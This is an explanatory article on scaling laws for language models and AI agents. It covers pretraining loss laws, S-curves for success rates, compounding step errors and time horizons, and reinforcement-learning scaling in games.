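# Do AI Agents Improve by a Power Law, or Is Transformer Scaling Reaching a Limit?

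## What is a scaling law, and what would it mean for an agent to follow one?

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a neural network's performance to its size, the amount of data it was trained on, and the amount of computation used to train it. The best-known scaling laws describe how well large language models predict text. Developers now run these models as agents, which search the web, write and execute code, and work at a task for hours. The laws for text prediction do not establish whether agents improve as regularly, because they describe prediction accuracy rather than success at tasks.

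### The laws for predicting text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine those probabilities. During pretraining, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model gives more probability to the token that actually came next in a large body of text. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a network design from 2017 in which the processing of each token can draw directly on every earlier token in the input.

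Error is usually measured by the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. The loss would be about 0.69 if the model always gave the correct token a probability of one half, and zero if it always gave it a probability of one.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and measured how the loss fell. As long as neither data nor computation held the model back, the loss L followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

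L(N) ∝ N^−0.076

A power law is a relation y = kx^a, in which multiplying x by a fixed factor always multiplies y by a fixed factor. Here, doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, a cut of 5%. The percentage cut is the same for small and large models, which makes the law useful for planning. But halving the loss through size alone would take roughly 9,000 times the parameters. The exponents for the other resources were also small, 0.095 for the amount of data and 0.050 for training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations). The network's proportions, such as its depth relative to its width, hardly affected the loss, but the type of network did. The LSTM, an older design, predicted tokens early in a passage as well as a transformer of the same size, but did worse on later ones.

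Adding parameters without adding data soon stops helping, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to divide it between the two. Kaplan and colleagues put most of it into parameters. Two years later, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as the earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests, and its ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. One ratio works at nearly every scale because the exponents for parameters and data are almost equal, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025).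 Other groups have also found that the two should grow equally, according to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, though better data seems to lower the best ratio.

The 2022 formula also contains a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. E is the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Only the loss above E shrinks as a power law.

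Kaplan and colleagues also expected the curve to level off, and they tried to estimate where. Under their split of compute between model size and data, data grew so slowly with compute that two of their laws contradicted each other at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten. They conjectured that transformers might reach their best possible performance near that point. Under the 2022 split, data grows much faster. With the same exponents, the two curves are then almost parallel and meet only at a scale beyond practical reach. One of the earliest predicted limits on transformers therefore resulted largely from how compute was split.

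Nobody has a settled explanation of why the loss follows a power law. The 2020 paper acknowledged this, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the reason as unclear. Extrapolation therefore relies on the curves' long track record rather than on a theory that would predict where they stop holding.

### What changes with an agent

An agent here means a language model running in a loop. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a model plus a harness, the software that builds the model's prompts, calls its tools and tracks the task's progress. The model proposes an action, such as a search query or a command. The harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses its next action based on that result. An agentic task is any task that has this form. A typical example is finding out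 why a program crashes, where the agent runs the program, reads the error message, guesses the cause, changes a line and runs it again.

The pretraining laws cover little of what matters for agents. The outcome of interest is usually whether the agent completed the task. Besides pretraining, developers can increase reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding the outcomes of its own actions), the tokens a model uses while it works, the number of attempts, and the hours it has in an environment. A better harness can also raise the score of an unchanged model. The 2024 Interconnects newsletter essay *How scaling changes model behavior* says, "Agents are often associated with scaling laws. I have no idea why." This is a fair remark about the pretraining laws, but it leaves open whether agents have regularities of their own. Anyone who claims such a regularity has to name the resource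 being increased, the measure of performance, and the curve that relates them.

A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot keep rising as a power law. Suppose an agent solves 20% of its tasks and each tenfold increase in compute doubles that share. It would solve 40% after one increase, 80% after two, and an impossible 160% after three. Researchers can either fit a different curve to success rates or measure something without an upper bound, such as the time horizon. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that it is predicted to complete at a stated success rate.

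### Three curves that are often one curve

Researchers use three kinds of curve to describe success rates. In one, the failure rate follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in the resource removes the same fraction of the remaining failures. For example, *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) tracked the negative logarithm of the success rate over repeated attempts at mathematics problems. This quantity is nearly the same as the failure rate when failures are rare. On any single problem, it falls exponentially with the number of attempts, which is much faster than a power law. The power law appears only in the average over problems, because the set includes a tail of problems on which a single attempt almost never succeeds.

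Another shape is log-linear, where the score rises by a fixed number of points each time the resource grows tenfold. Plotted against the resource on a logarithmic axis, the score is a straight line. That line eventually passes 100%, so it can describe only part of the range.

The log-sigmoid is an S-curve against the logarithm of the resource t:

S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid/t)^b)

Smax is the ceiling, the score that the curve approaches as t grows. The score reaches half the ceiling at t = tmid, and b sets how steeply it climbs. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) uses this curve, with a starting score added, for reinforcement learning. *EdgeBench* (2026) uses it for agents that work at a task for half a day or more.

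These look like rival hypotheses. To see how they are related, set Smax = 1 and divide the success rate by the failure rate:

S/(1 − S) = (t/tmid)^b

The odds of success thus follow an exact power law along the whole curve. Once t is much larger than tmid, S is close to 1, and the failure rate follows a power law as well:

1 − S ≈ (tmid/t)^b

With b = 1, ten times the resource then removes about nine tenths of the remaining failures.

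The same curve looks straight in the middle when S is plotted against the natural logarithm of t. Its slope on that plot is b·S(1 − S), which peaks at S = 0.5 and is still three quarters of its peak at S = 0.25 and S = 0.75, so a log-linear fit will do well between those two scores. That stretch covers a ninefold range of t if b = 1, and an 81-fold range if b = 0.5, which is more than many experiments span. Two teams could study the same agent, one in the middle of the curve and one near the top, and report a log-linear law and a power law respectively, with each being right about the range it measured.

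The ceiling does make a difference. The table compares a curve that approaches 100% success with one that approaches 60%, both with b = 1 and tmid = 1.

| Resource t | Score if Smax = 1 | Failure rate | Score if Smax = 0.6 | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.41 |

Both scores flatten between t = 10 and t = 100, with one agent gaining eight points and the other about five. Someone who plotted only the scores might conclude that both agents had stopped improving. But the agent that gains eight points eliminates about nine in ten of its failures, while the other eliminates about one in ten. When the score's ceiling, Smax, is below 1, the failure rate is the sum of a fixed part, 1 − Smax, and a part that shrinks as a power law. The 2022 loss formula has the same structure, with E as the fixed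 part. A power law and an S-curve are therefore often compatible, and it is more useful to ask whether the ceiling is below full success.

This question is harder to answer from data than the algebra suggests. Khatri and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and its score levelled off near 0.65. Fitting a power law with a ceiling to the stretch from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours (hours of computation on one processor) gave a ceiling of 1.0. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours instead gave 0.74. The log-sigmoid gave 0.645 both times. The power law gave the right ceiling only when they fitted it to the high-compute end of the run alone, as one would expect if it describes the top of an S-curve but not the middle.

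Even a log-sigmoid fit needs data from the part of the curve that bends. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted log-linear and log-sigmoid curves to two reinforcement learning runs. The two curves often fitted almost equally well, each explaining over 99% of the variation on average. When the researchers nearly doubled the compute, the run trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the log-linear curve, while the run trained on mathematics and code bent towards a plateau. The quality of the earlier fits had not distinguished the two cases. Choosing among S-curves is no easier. In *EdgeBench*, four different S-curves fitted almost equally well, and not all of them imply a power law in the last remaining failures.

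### Four meanings of "limit"

People who say scaling is reaching a limit may mean any of four things, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

People who say scaling is reaching a limit may mean diminishing returns. In that sense the pretraining laws have described a limit since 2020, since each doubling of parameters cuts the loss by 5%, and each cut is smaller than the last. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes a similar claim about MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. It estimates that each further tenfold increase in compute adds only one or two percentage points, and that this gain shrinks as a power of compute. But returns shrink on the upper part of any log-sigmoid. The slope there falls as t^−b whether the ceiling is 0.6 or 1, so the slope alone is not evidence of a wall. Whether the returns still justify the cost is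 an economic question, and the last few points may be worth a great deal to someone who needs a reliable agent.

A ceiling is a stronger claim. It means that adding more of the resource will never raise the score above some level short of full success. Khatri and colleagues found that different recipes for reinforcement learning approach different ceilings. In one comparison, they raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 by computing the model's final layer with greater numerical precision, and the model was still a transformer. A fitted ceiling therefore applies to a particular model, training method, harness and set of tasks, and attributing it to the architecture requires further evidence.

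Progress can also stop because inputs run out, even if the scaling law still holds. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model ten times as large needs ten times as much text and about a hundred times as much compute. That much text may not exist, or nobody may be willing to pay for the chips and electricity.

Finally, the test may no longer be able to measure improvement. If 5% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, an agent that is always right will score about 95%, and a curve fitted to the scores of improving agents will show a ceiling there. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* fits an upper bound near 95% for MMLU-Pro, but the scores alone don't show how much of the missing 5% is due to the models and how much to the questions. Tests of agents have a similar limit, because an agent that completes every task has a measured failure rate of zero, and further improvement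 will not show until someone writes harder tasks.

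## How does better prediction of the next word turn into success on a long task?

Pretraining makes a model less likely to get the next token wrong, and a long task is a chain of steps that each take many tokens. To connect the two, suppose that a task has n steps, that the agent gets each step right with probability p whatever happened before, and that one wrong step ruins the task. The agent then succeeds with probability p^n. Setting this to one half gives the agent's 50% horizon in steps:

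n = ln 0.5 / ln p

The horizon is 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 steps at p = 0.999. When p is close to 1, the horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the step error, 1 − p, so halving the error doubles the horizon.

Suppose the step error falls with training compute C as C^−0.3, an exponent chosen only for illustration. Since 10^−0.3 is about 0.5, ten times the compute roughly halves the error. The table starts from an agent that gets 4% of its steps wrong.

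| Compute | Step error | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | 50% horizon (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 66% | 2% | 17 |
| 10 | 2% | 82% | 13% | 34 |
| 100 | 1% | 90% | 37% | 69 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 95% | 61% | 138 |
| 10,000 | 0.25% | 98% | 78% | 277 |

As step accuracy rises from 96% to 98%, 99%, 99.5% and 99.75%, each gain is smaller than the last, but the horizon doubles every time. The horizon follows a power law in compute with an exponent of about 0.3, while success on the 100-step task follows an S-curve whose ceiling is 100%.

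How much the horizon grows depends heavily on how fast the step error falls with compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of only 0.05. If the step error fell that slowly, ten times the compute would lengthen the horizon by 12%, and doubling the horizon would take about a million times the compute. But there is no reason to expect the two exponents to match. One decision in a coding task can take hundreds of tokens, most of which don't affect whether the decision is right, and reinforcement learning improves decisions in ways the pretraining loss does not measure. The formula shows how small gains could add up to success on long tasks, but experiments are needed to show whether they do.

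### A task with nothing to figure out

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested models on a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the total. The models came from the Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Gemma3 (4 to 27 billion) families and answered without writing out any reasoning.

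All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of making no mistakes by turn 15. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, although they had little room to improve on a single turn, and the gains from size did not visibly shrink. The researchers did not fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per family.

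The models failed so early partly because their accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. Either the growing length of the conversation or the mistakes in it could cause this. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was below its starting level even with a fully correct history, so length does some harm, and it fell further as they inserted more wrong answers. They call this second effect self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to follow mistakes with more mistakes. Models with over 200 billion parameters had almost no trouble with length but still self-conditioned, so p^n with a fixed p is too optimistic for them.

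By contrast, Qwen3 models trained through reinforcement learning to think before answering were about as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. This may be because the training rewards correct answers rather than likely continuations, or because each turn's reasoning starts afresh. Reasoning also raised the number of additions a model could do in a single turn with 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, managed no more than six, while its reasoning counterpart R1 managed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the task is artificial, but something like self-conditioning also appears in agents. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures on three agent benchmarks and judged that self-conditioning resembled about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions that need research), 33% on WebShop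 (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in text form). They warn that such judgements are subjective.

### Do errors compound fatally?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, used the same formula to reach a much more pessimistic conclusion in a 2023 slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". A model that produces one token at a time has some chance of making an error at each token. If it can't recover from errors, the chance that a long answer is correct shrinks exponentially with its length. Sinha and colleagues cite the slide for its similar assumptions.

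The algebra is correct given the assumptions, but it only limits how often a particular model succeeds at a task of a particular length, and p is not fixed. An agent that completes a 69-step task half the time at p = 0.99 completes it 93% of the time at p = 0.999. Compounding puts a lasting limit on task length only if the step error cannot fall below some minimum. If scaling could never push the error below 0.1%, for example, the 50% horizon would never exceed 693 steps.

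The other weak assumption is that every error is fatal. An agent that writes a faulty line of code can fix it once the program crashes. If the agent repairs a share r of its errors before they do any harm, only (1 − p)(1 − r) of its steps count as failures, and its horizon grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − r). An agent with p = 0.99 that repairs nine errors in ten has a horizon of about 690 steps instead of 69.

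The size of r in practice is less clear. Sinha and colleagues tried telling models to recheck their running total at every turn. The Gemma3 models did better at first, but the checks filled up their context (the text a model can take in at once) and accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check itself. Removing old turns from the context worked better, but this is only an option when the agent no longer needs them. Repair also depends on the environment. An agent can easily detect a crash, but it may get no signal that it has misread its instructions, and it can't take back an email. LeCun's argument doesn't prove that agents can't complete long tasks, but it does apply to errors that the agent can't notice or undo.

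### Testing for a constant failure rate

If agents made errors at a steady rate and rarely recovered from them, their success rate would fall exponentially as tasks got longer. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that this roughly described data from METR, a research organisation that times human experts on software tasks and has AI agents attempt the same ones. Ord measured task length in minutes of human working time instead of steps. Under this model, an agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. The exponential fitted about as well as METR's own S-curve, with one fewer parameter. Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks which must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering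 from mistakes.

If an agent fails at a constant rate throughout a task, its 80% horizon (the length of task it completes 80% of the time) should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had estimated horizons of 15 minutes and 59 minutes. Their ratio is 0.25, which matches the prediction within the margin of error.

A constant failure rate fits a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, much worse. METR (2026), after correcting a mistake in its fitting procedure, put the model's 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. A constant failure rate would imply an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, but METR's analysis implies a little over one hour, about a tenth of the 50% horizon. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because METR's curve is very sensitive to occasional failures on easy tasks. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded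 at every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to over two hours, about a quarter of the 50% horizon. A few failures on very short tasks therefore account for much of the discrepancy, though the remaining gap is still some evidence against a constant rate.

Ord has since abandoned the constant rate because of an analysis by Hamilton (2026), who fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis:

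S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here S is the probability of success on a task of length t, λ sets the time scale, and k determines how the failure rate changes. If k = 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord puts the typical value at about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for humans. He notes that k hardly changed as models improved, so the progress came from changes in λ. With k = 0.6, the 80% horizon is 15% of the 50% horizon.

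The data do not show that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets into a task, because a mix of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern, as Ord noted in a 2025 footnote. Suppose that half of all tasks have a half-life of 1 hour, the other half have a half-life of 100 hours, and the failure rate within each task is constant. Across the whole set, the 50% horizon is 4.9 hours and the 80% horizon is about 44 minutes. The ratio is again 15%, even though the failure rate doesn't fall during any task, because most of the long tasks that the agent completes are the easy kind. Real tasks do seem to be mixed in this way. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third of tasks of about two hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

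Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that whenever the 80% horizon on METR's type of curve is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, exactly that curve could have come from either a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates or tasks whose failure rates rise as the agent works. Measuring the curve more precisely would not help to distinguish between these two possibilities.

Zhao also ran an experiment that suggests p depends on the length of the task. Each problem was a chain of small calculations in which each result fed into the next, and the first 24 steps of a 48-step chain were identical to a 24-step chain. Qwen3-8B attempted 100 such problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when another 24 steps followed. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in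 the prompt, although these added only 144 tokens. With another model, gpt-oss-20b, lengthening the chain from 48 to 96 steps cut success on the first 48 by about 31 percentage points. These were arithmetic exercises rather than agentic tasks, but they show that an identical step can be harder inside a longer task, so a step error measured on short tasks may be too low for long ones.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that the difficulty of METR's tasks for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then rises steadily. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This means a steady doubling of the horizon can't be converted directly into a steady fall in step error.

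### Larger models take fewer steps

The number of steps, n, depends partly on the agent, though the discussion so far has treated it as a property of the task. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained three web-browsing agents of different sizes on the same data, mostly successful runs by an agent built on GPT-5.4. The agents see screenshots and respond by clicking, scrolling and typing. Larger agents succeeded more often on both main benchmarks.

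| Parameters | Online-Mind2Web | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 57.3% | 80.8% |
| 9 billion | 63.4% | 86.6% |
| 27 billion | 72.3% | 89.3% |

On Online-Mind2Web, the harder of the two benchmarks, scores rise by 17 points per tenfold increase in model size between the first two models and by 19 between the last two, which is close to log-linear. On WebVoyager the gains shrink. This fits an S-curve, with Online-Mind2Web in the middle and WebVoyager in the upper part, but three model sizes can't establish a law.

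The larger agents also took fewer steps on average. At every size, success fell as runs grew longer, and it fell more steeply on the harder benchmarks. This agrees with the compounding model, in which a larger agent can improve both by making fewer errors per step and by needing fewer steps. But length and failure are also correlated because hard tasks take more steps, and because an agent that has gone off track keeps acting, which makes the run longer.

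### Systematic errors and random slips

An agent can have the wrong idea and fail the same way every time, or it can make a slip it would not repeat on another attempt. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) separated these two kinds of error by running a model on the same question at least 30 times in most experiments. Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the truth, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. The total error is the squared bias plus the variance.

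The study compared Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, as a proxy for difficulty. Bias fell with model size at a similar rate in every group. Variance fell more slowly on harder questions, and in the hardest group it fell more slowly than bias. Larger models made fewer errors overall, but on the hardest questions a larger share of their errors were inconsistent, though this trend was noisy.

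In another experiment, the researchers trained small transformers to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The loss on the next token fell with model size as a clean power law. The researchers then let each model run on its own output, so each move started where the last one ended. In these runs, bias fell much faster with size than variance, meaning that the models improved faster at heading for the right place than at following a steady path to it. The loss curve did not show this difference between the two kinds of error.

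In real models, longer runs were also markedly less consistent than shorter ones, even though their scores were similar. The researchers found this on SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in real software, by splitting each task's runs at the median number of actions. Because this compares runs on the same task, difficulty alone does not explain the difference in consistency.

Random errors are easier to reduce than systematic ones. When Hägele and colleagues averaged E independent answers from o4-mini to science questions, the variance fell in proportion to 1/E, and the bias stayed the same. An agent can use this method when it can start over, but not for actions such as purchases, where each attempt has a real effect.

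### Why averages look smooth while single abilities jump

In the table at the start of this section, the first three tenfold increases in compute raise the success rate from 66% to 95% on the ten-step task and from 2% to 61% on the 100-step task. Someone who tested only the longer task would see the smallest model fail almost every time and larger models seem to gain a new ability. Researchers reported many such jumps in the early 2020s and called them emergent abilities. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of them were a mirage created by the metric. If a test gives credit only when every token of an answer is right, gradual improvement per token looks like a sudden jump. A score with partial credit shows the improvement as gradual.

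This explains how steady progress can look sudden when a task is scored all-or-nothing. That score is still often the one that matters for agentic tasks, because someone who needs all 100 steps done gets little from an agent that fails at step 60.

Progress on single tokens, meanwhile, is abrupt. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the loss on individual tokens through more than 100 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. A typical token's loss stayed on a plateau, dropped over a short stretch of training, and settled on a lower plateau. The drops had much the same shape for different tokens but came at very different times. The number of tokens learned around a given training step declined roughly as a power law in the step number.

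This makes the average follow a smooth curve. If the number of tokens learned around step τ is proportional to τ^−(1+α), then the number still to be learned after step T is proportional to T^−α. The part of the loss that training can still remove shrinks at the same rate. Wang and colleagues reconstructed the slope of the measured loss curve from the learning times and a single shared shape for the drops. They also used the learning times to give more weight to texts whose tokens the model was due to learn next, and the loss fell 11% faster. Their account doesn't establish why the learning times follow a power law, but they suggest that it reflects the structure of language, with a few common patterns and many rare ones.

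Agent benchmarks also average over many separate abilities. If the tasks become solvable at widely spread levels of compute, the overall score will rise smoothly, even if each task goes from almost never solved to almost always solved within a narrow range of compute. If many tasks depend on the same missing skill, the score may stay flat and then jump. Developers can't tell from the pretraining loss which of these will happen, because the loss weights every token equally, while success on a long task may depend on only a few. They could forecast the next model's loss correctly and still not know which tasks it will be able to finish.

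## Does more training compute make better agents in a predictable way?

The loss does not show which tasks an agent will complete, so researchers have tried to relate training compute directly to scores. For pretraining, they mostly compare models that others have released, because training a series of large models would cost too much. For reinforcement learning (RL), they can run controlled experiments, but the most careful ones use video games or mathematics problems, which differ from the software and research tasks that people give to agents.

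### Forecasting agent scores from ordinary tests

Compute alone doesn't predict ability well across companies, because some developers get much more ability than others from the same amount. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, therefore put an intermediate step between compute and agent scores. They compiled results on eight standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming for 77 public models from 21 families, all with pretraining only. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. Three combinations of the eight scores captured about 97% of the variation between models, and the first, roughly a weighted average of all eight, captured nearly 80%. The second gave more weight to mathematics and code, and the third mainly to programming.

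Within each family, the first factor, q, rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute C:

q = θ ln C + ν

The slope θ differed between families. Ten times the compute raised q by 0.52 in Meta's Llama-2 models but by only 0.13 in OPT, an older family from the same company. An S-curve then converted the factors into a success rate S on the task that the researchers wanted to predict. With a single factor, it is

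ln(S/(1 − S)) = βq + α

where β and α are fitted constants. Putting the first equation into the second gives S/(1 − S) ∝ C^(βθ). Within a family, the odds of success follow a power law in compute, as they do on any log-sigmoid with a ceiling of 100%.

Ruan and colleagues applied the method to AgentBench and AgentBoard, two sets of agentic tasks such as querying a database or shopping on a simulated website. They fitted the curve on models weaker than GPT-3.5 and predicted GPT-4's scores closely. Programming ability mattered most for the agent scores.

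This suggests that in 2024 skill as an agent was largely a by-product of general and programming ability. That may be less true now, because developers use RL to train models directly on agentic tasks, and some add agentic data earlier in training, as with the search agent AgentFounder. The method also can't reveal a ceiling, because the fitted curve approaches zero error by construction, so extrapolating it far enough will always lead to a forecast of success.

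### The best score a pretraining budget can buy

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how well a model with a given amount of pretraining compute could perform after post-training, which covers everything done to a model after pretraining, including RL. They used about 5,000 existing model evaluations and over 2,000 new ones. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that 98% of post-trained models stayed below, and fitted an S-curve to these near-best scores. For models pretrained with 10^24 arithmetic operations, the curve gave 83% on IFEval (following instructions), 54% on the hardest problems in MATH (competition mathematics) and 42% on GPQA (graduate-level science).

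To test whether the curve held over time, they fitted it to models from one period and checked it against models from the next, using four periods, the last ending in March 2025. On four of the six tests, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This measure can't rule out a curve that is far too high, because even if every model fell below it, the share would be only two points off. But a second measure, which also penalises curves that are too high, was stable as well.

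The exceptions were MATH and, to a lesser extent, IFEval, where newer models beat the old curve at the same compute. Zhang and colleagues then evaluated 2,400 more models, released as late as March 2026. The best of them still stayed under the old curve on most tests, but rose above it on MATH, mainly at high compute.

The change is even larger for models of a fixed size. Between the earliest and latest models in the data, the near-best score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on MATH, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge. Some of this presumably reflects more compute, since a developer can train a small model on much more text. Post-training accounts for some of the larger gain on MATH. Models with only pretraining were already close to the curve on MMLU-Pro, but well below it on MATH and IFEval.

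Pretraining compute therefore seems to limit what a model knows more tightly than what it can work out. None of the six tests is agentic, but I would guess from this pattern that agentic tasks resemble MATH, because a program can often check whether the agent succeeded and developers can train on the result. If so, the curve of agent scores against pretraining compute will move as post-training improves, and a plateau in one year's curve will be a poor guide to the next year's agents.

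### Finding a measure that scales smoothly

An agent in a game acts, sees the result and chooses its next move, so researchers can use games to study how RL scales on tasks of this form with little compute. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The networks learned through AlphaZero, which combines self-play with a search through possible future moves.

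Jones measured their strength in Elo, the rating system used in chess. The gap between two players' ratings gives the odds that the stronger one wins:

odds = 10^(gap/400)

In Hex, the best networks gained, between random and perfect play, about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in training compute. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains that Elo is a logarithmic scale, so a rating that rises linearly with the logarithm of compute implies a power law in playing strength. Each 400-point gain multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten, so in Hex those odds grow as C^1.25, where C is training compute and 1.25 is 500/400.

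A network with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of their games. Jones noted that the same odds arise in a trivial contest where each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. Perhaps each network has a pool of strategies that grows with compute, and the better strategy wins, but Jones presented the similarity only as a suggestive coincidence. Each one-step increase in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, and results on small boards predicted those on larger ones.

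Most tasks have no opponent, so researchers usually report the mean return, which is the average total reward per game. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) explained in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* that a game's scoring rules can make the mean return rise unevenly. In StarPilot, a shooting game, the agent earns one point for each enemy it destroys and ten for finishing the level. Reaching 5 or 10 points takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but reaching 15 or 20 takes little more, so the learning curve has bumps.

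Hilton and colleagues measured performance by the least compute that any model in the family needed to achieve a given return, instead of the return itself. On this measure, performance followed a power law in model size and in the amount of play. But because the measure is in units of compute, a developer can't use it to predict how many points a larger model will score.

One game, CoinRun, needed no substitute because the agent either collects the coin or doesn't. After the early stage of training, the ratio of successes to failures rose as a power of compute (C), with C^0.40 on easy levels and C^0.48 on hard ones.

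The researchers also studied delayed rewards with a toy task, labelling handwritten digits. They varied how far back the learning algorithm looked when it assigned credit for a reward. Beyond short delays, the amount of practice needed grew roughly in proportion to this horizon, while the scaling exponent seemed to change little. Long tasks may therefore require more training without making improvement less predictable. However, the toy task required no exploration, and an agent on a real long task may rarely find a reward.

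### A forecast at 100 times the compute

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on prediction than the earlier studies did. The Google DeepMind team fitted laws to small training runs, then tested their predictions on larger ones. They used StarPilot and Craftax, a more open-ended game in which the agent explores, fights enemies and descends through a series of levels. Both games use an algorithm to create new levels, so an agent can't do well by memorising a few of them.

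Before a large run, a developer has to choose the model's size and training settings. For the settings, Zheng and colleagues tried 49 combinations of learning rate (how far each update changes the network) and batch size (how much experience goes into each update) at several model sizes and compute budgets. They fitted power laws to the best combinations at budgets of up to 10^16 operations, then used those laws to choose settings for a budget of 10^17. In StarPilot, the chosen settings earned a mean return of 32.0, compared with 32.3 for the best combination in the search. In Craftax, the figures were 63.5 and 64.8.

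The best model size followed a power law in training compute C, growing as C^0.44 in StarPilot and C^0.43 in Craftax. These exponents are not far from the 0.5 expected for language models when parameters and data grow in equal proportion. At ten times the largest compute budget used for the fit, the law overestimated the best size by 31% in StarPilot and 3% in Craftax, but even the larger error barely reduced performance.

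To forecast performance itself, the team adapted Elo to games with one player. Two agents play the same set of levels, and whichever earns the higher return on a level wins that level, with ties counting as half a win. A one-point lead counts the same as a twenty-point lead. The team set the rating of an agent that acts at random to zero.

The ratings rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute raised them by 241 Elo in StarPilot and 224 in Craftax. Mean return was much less predictable. In StarPilot, a straight line fitted the small runs but predicted the larger ones poorly, and in Craftax it did not fit even the small runs.

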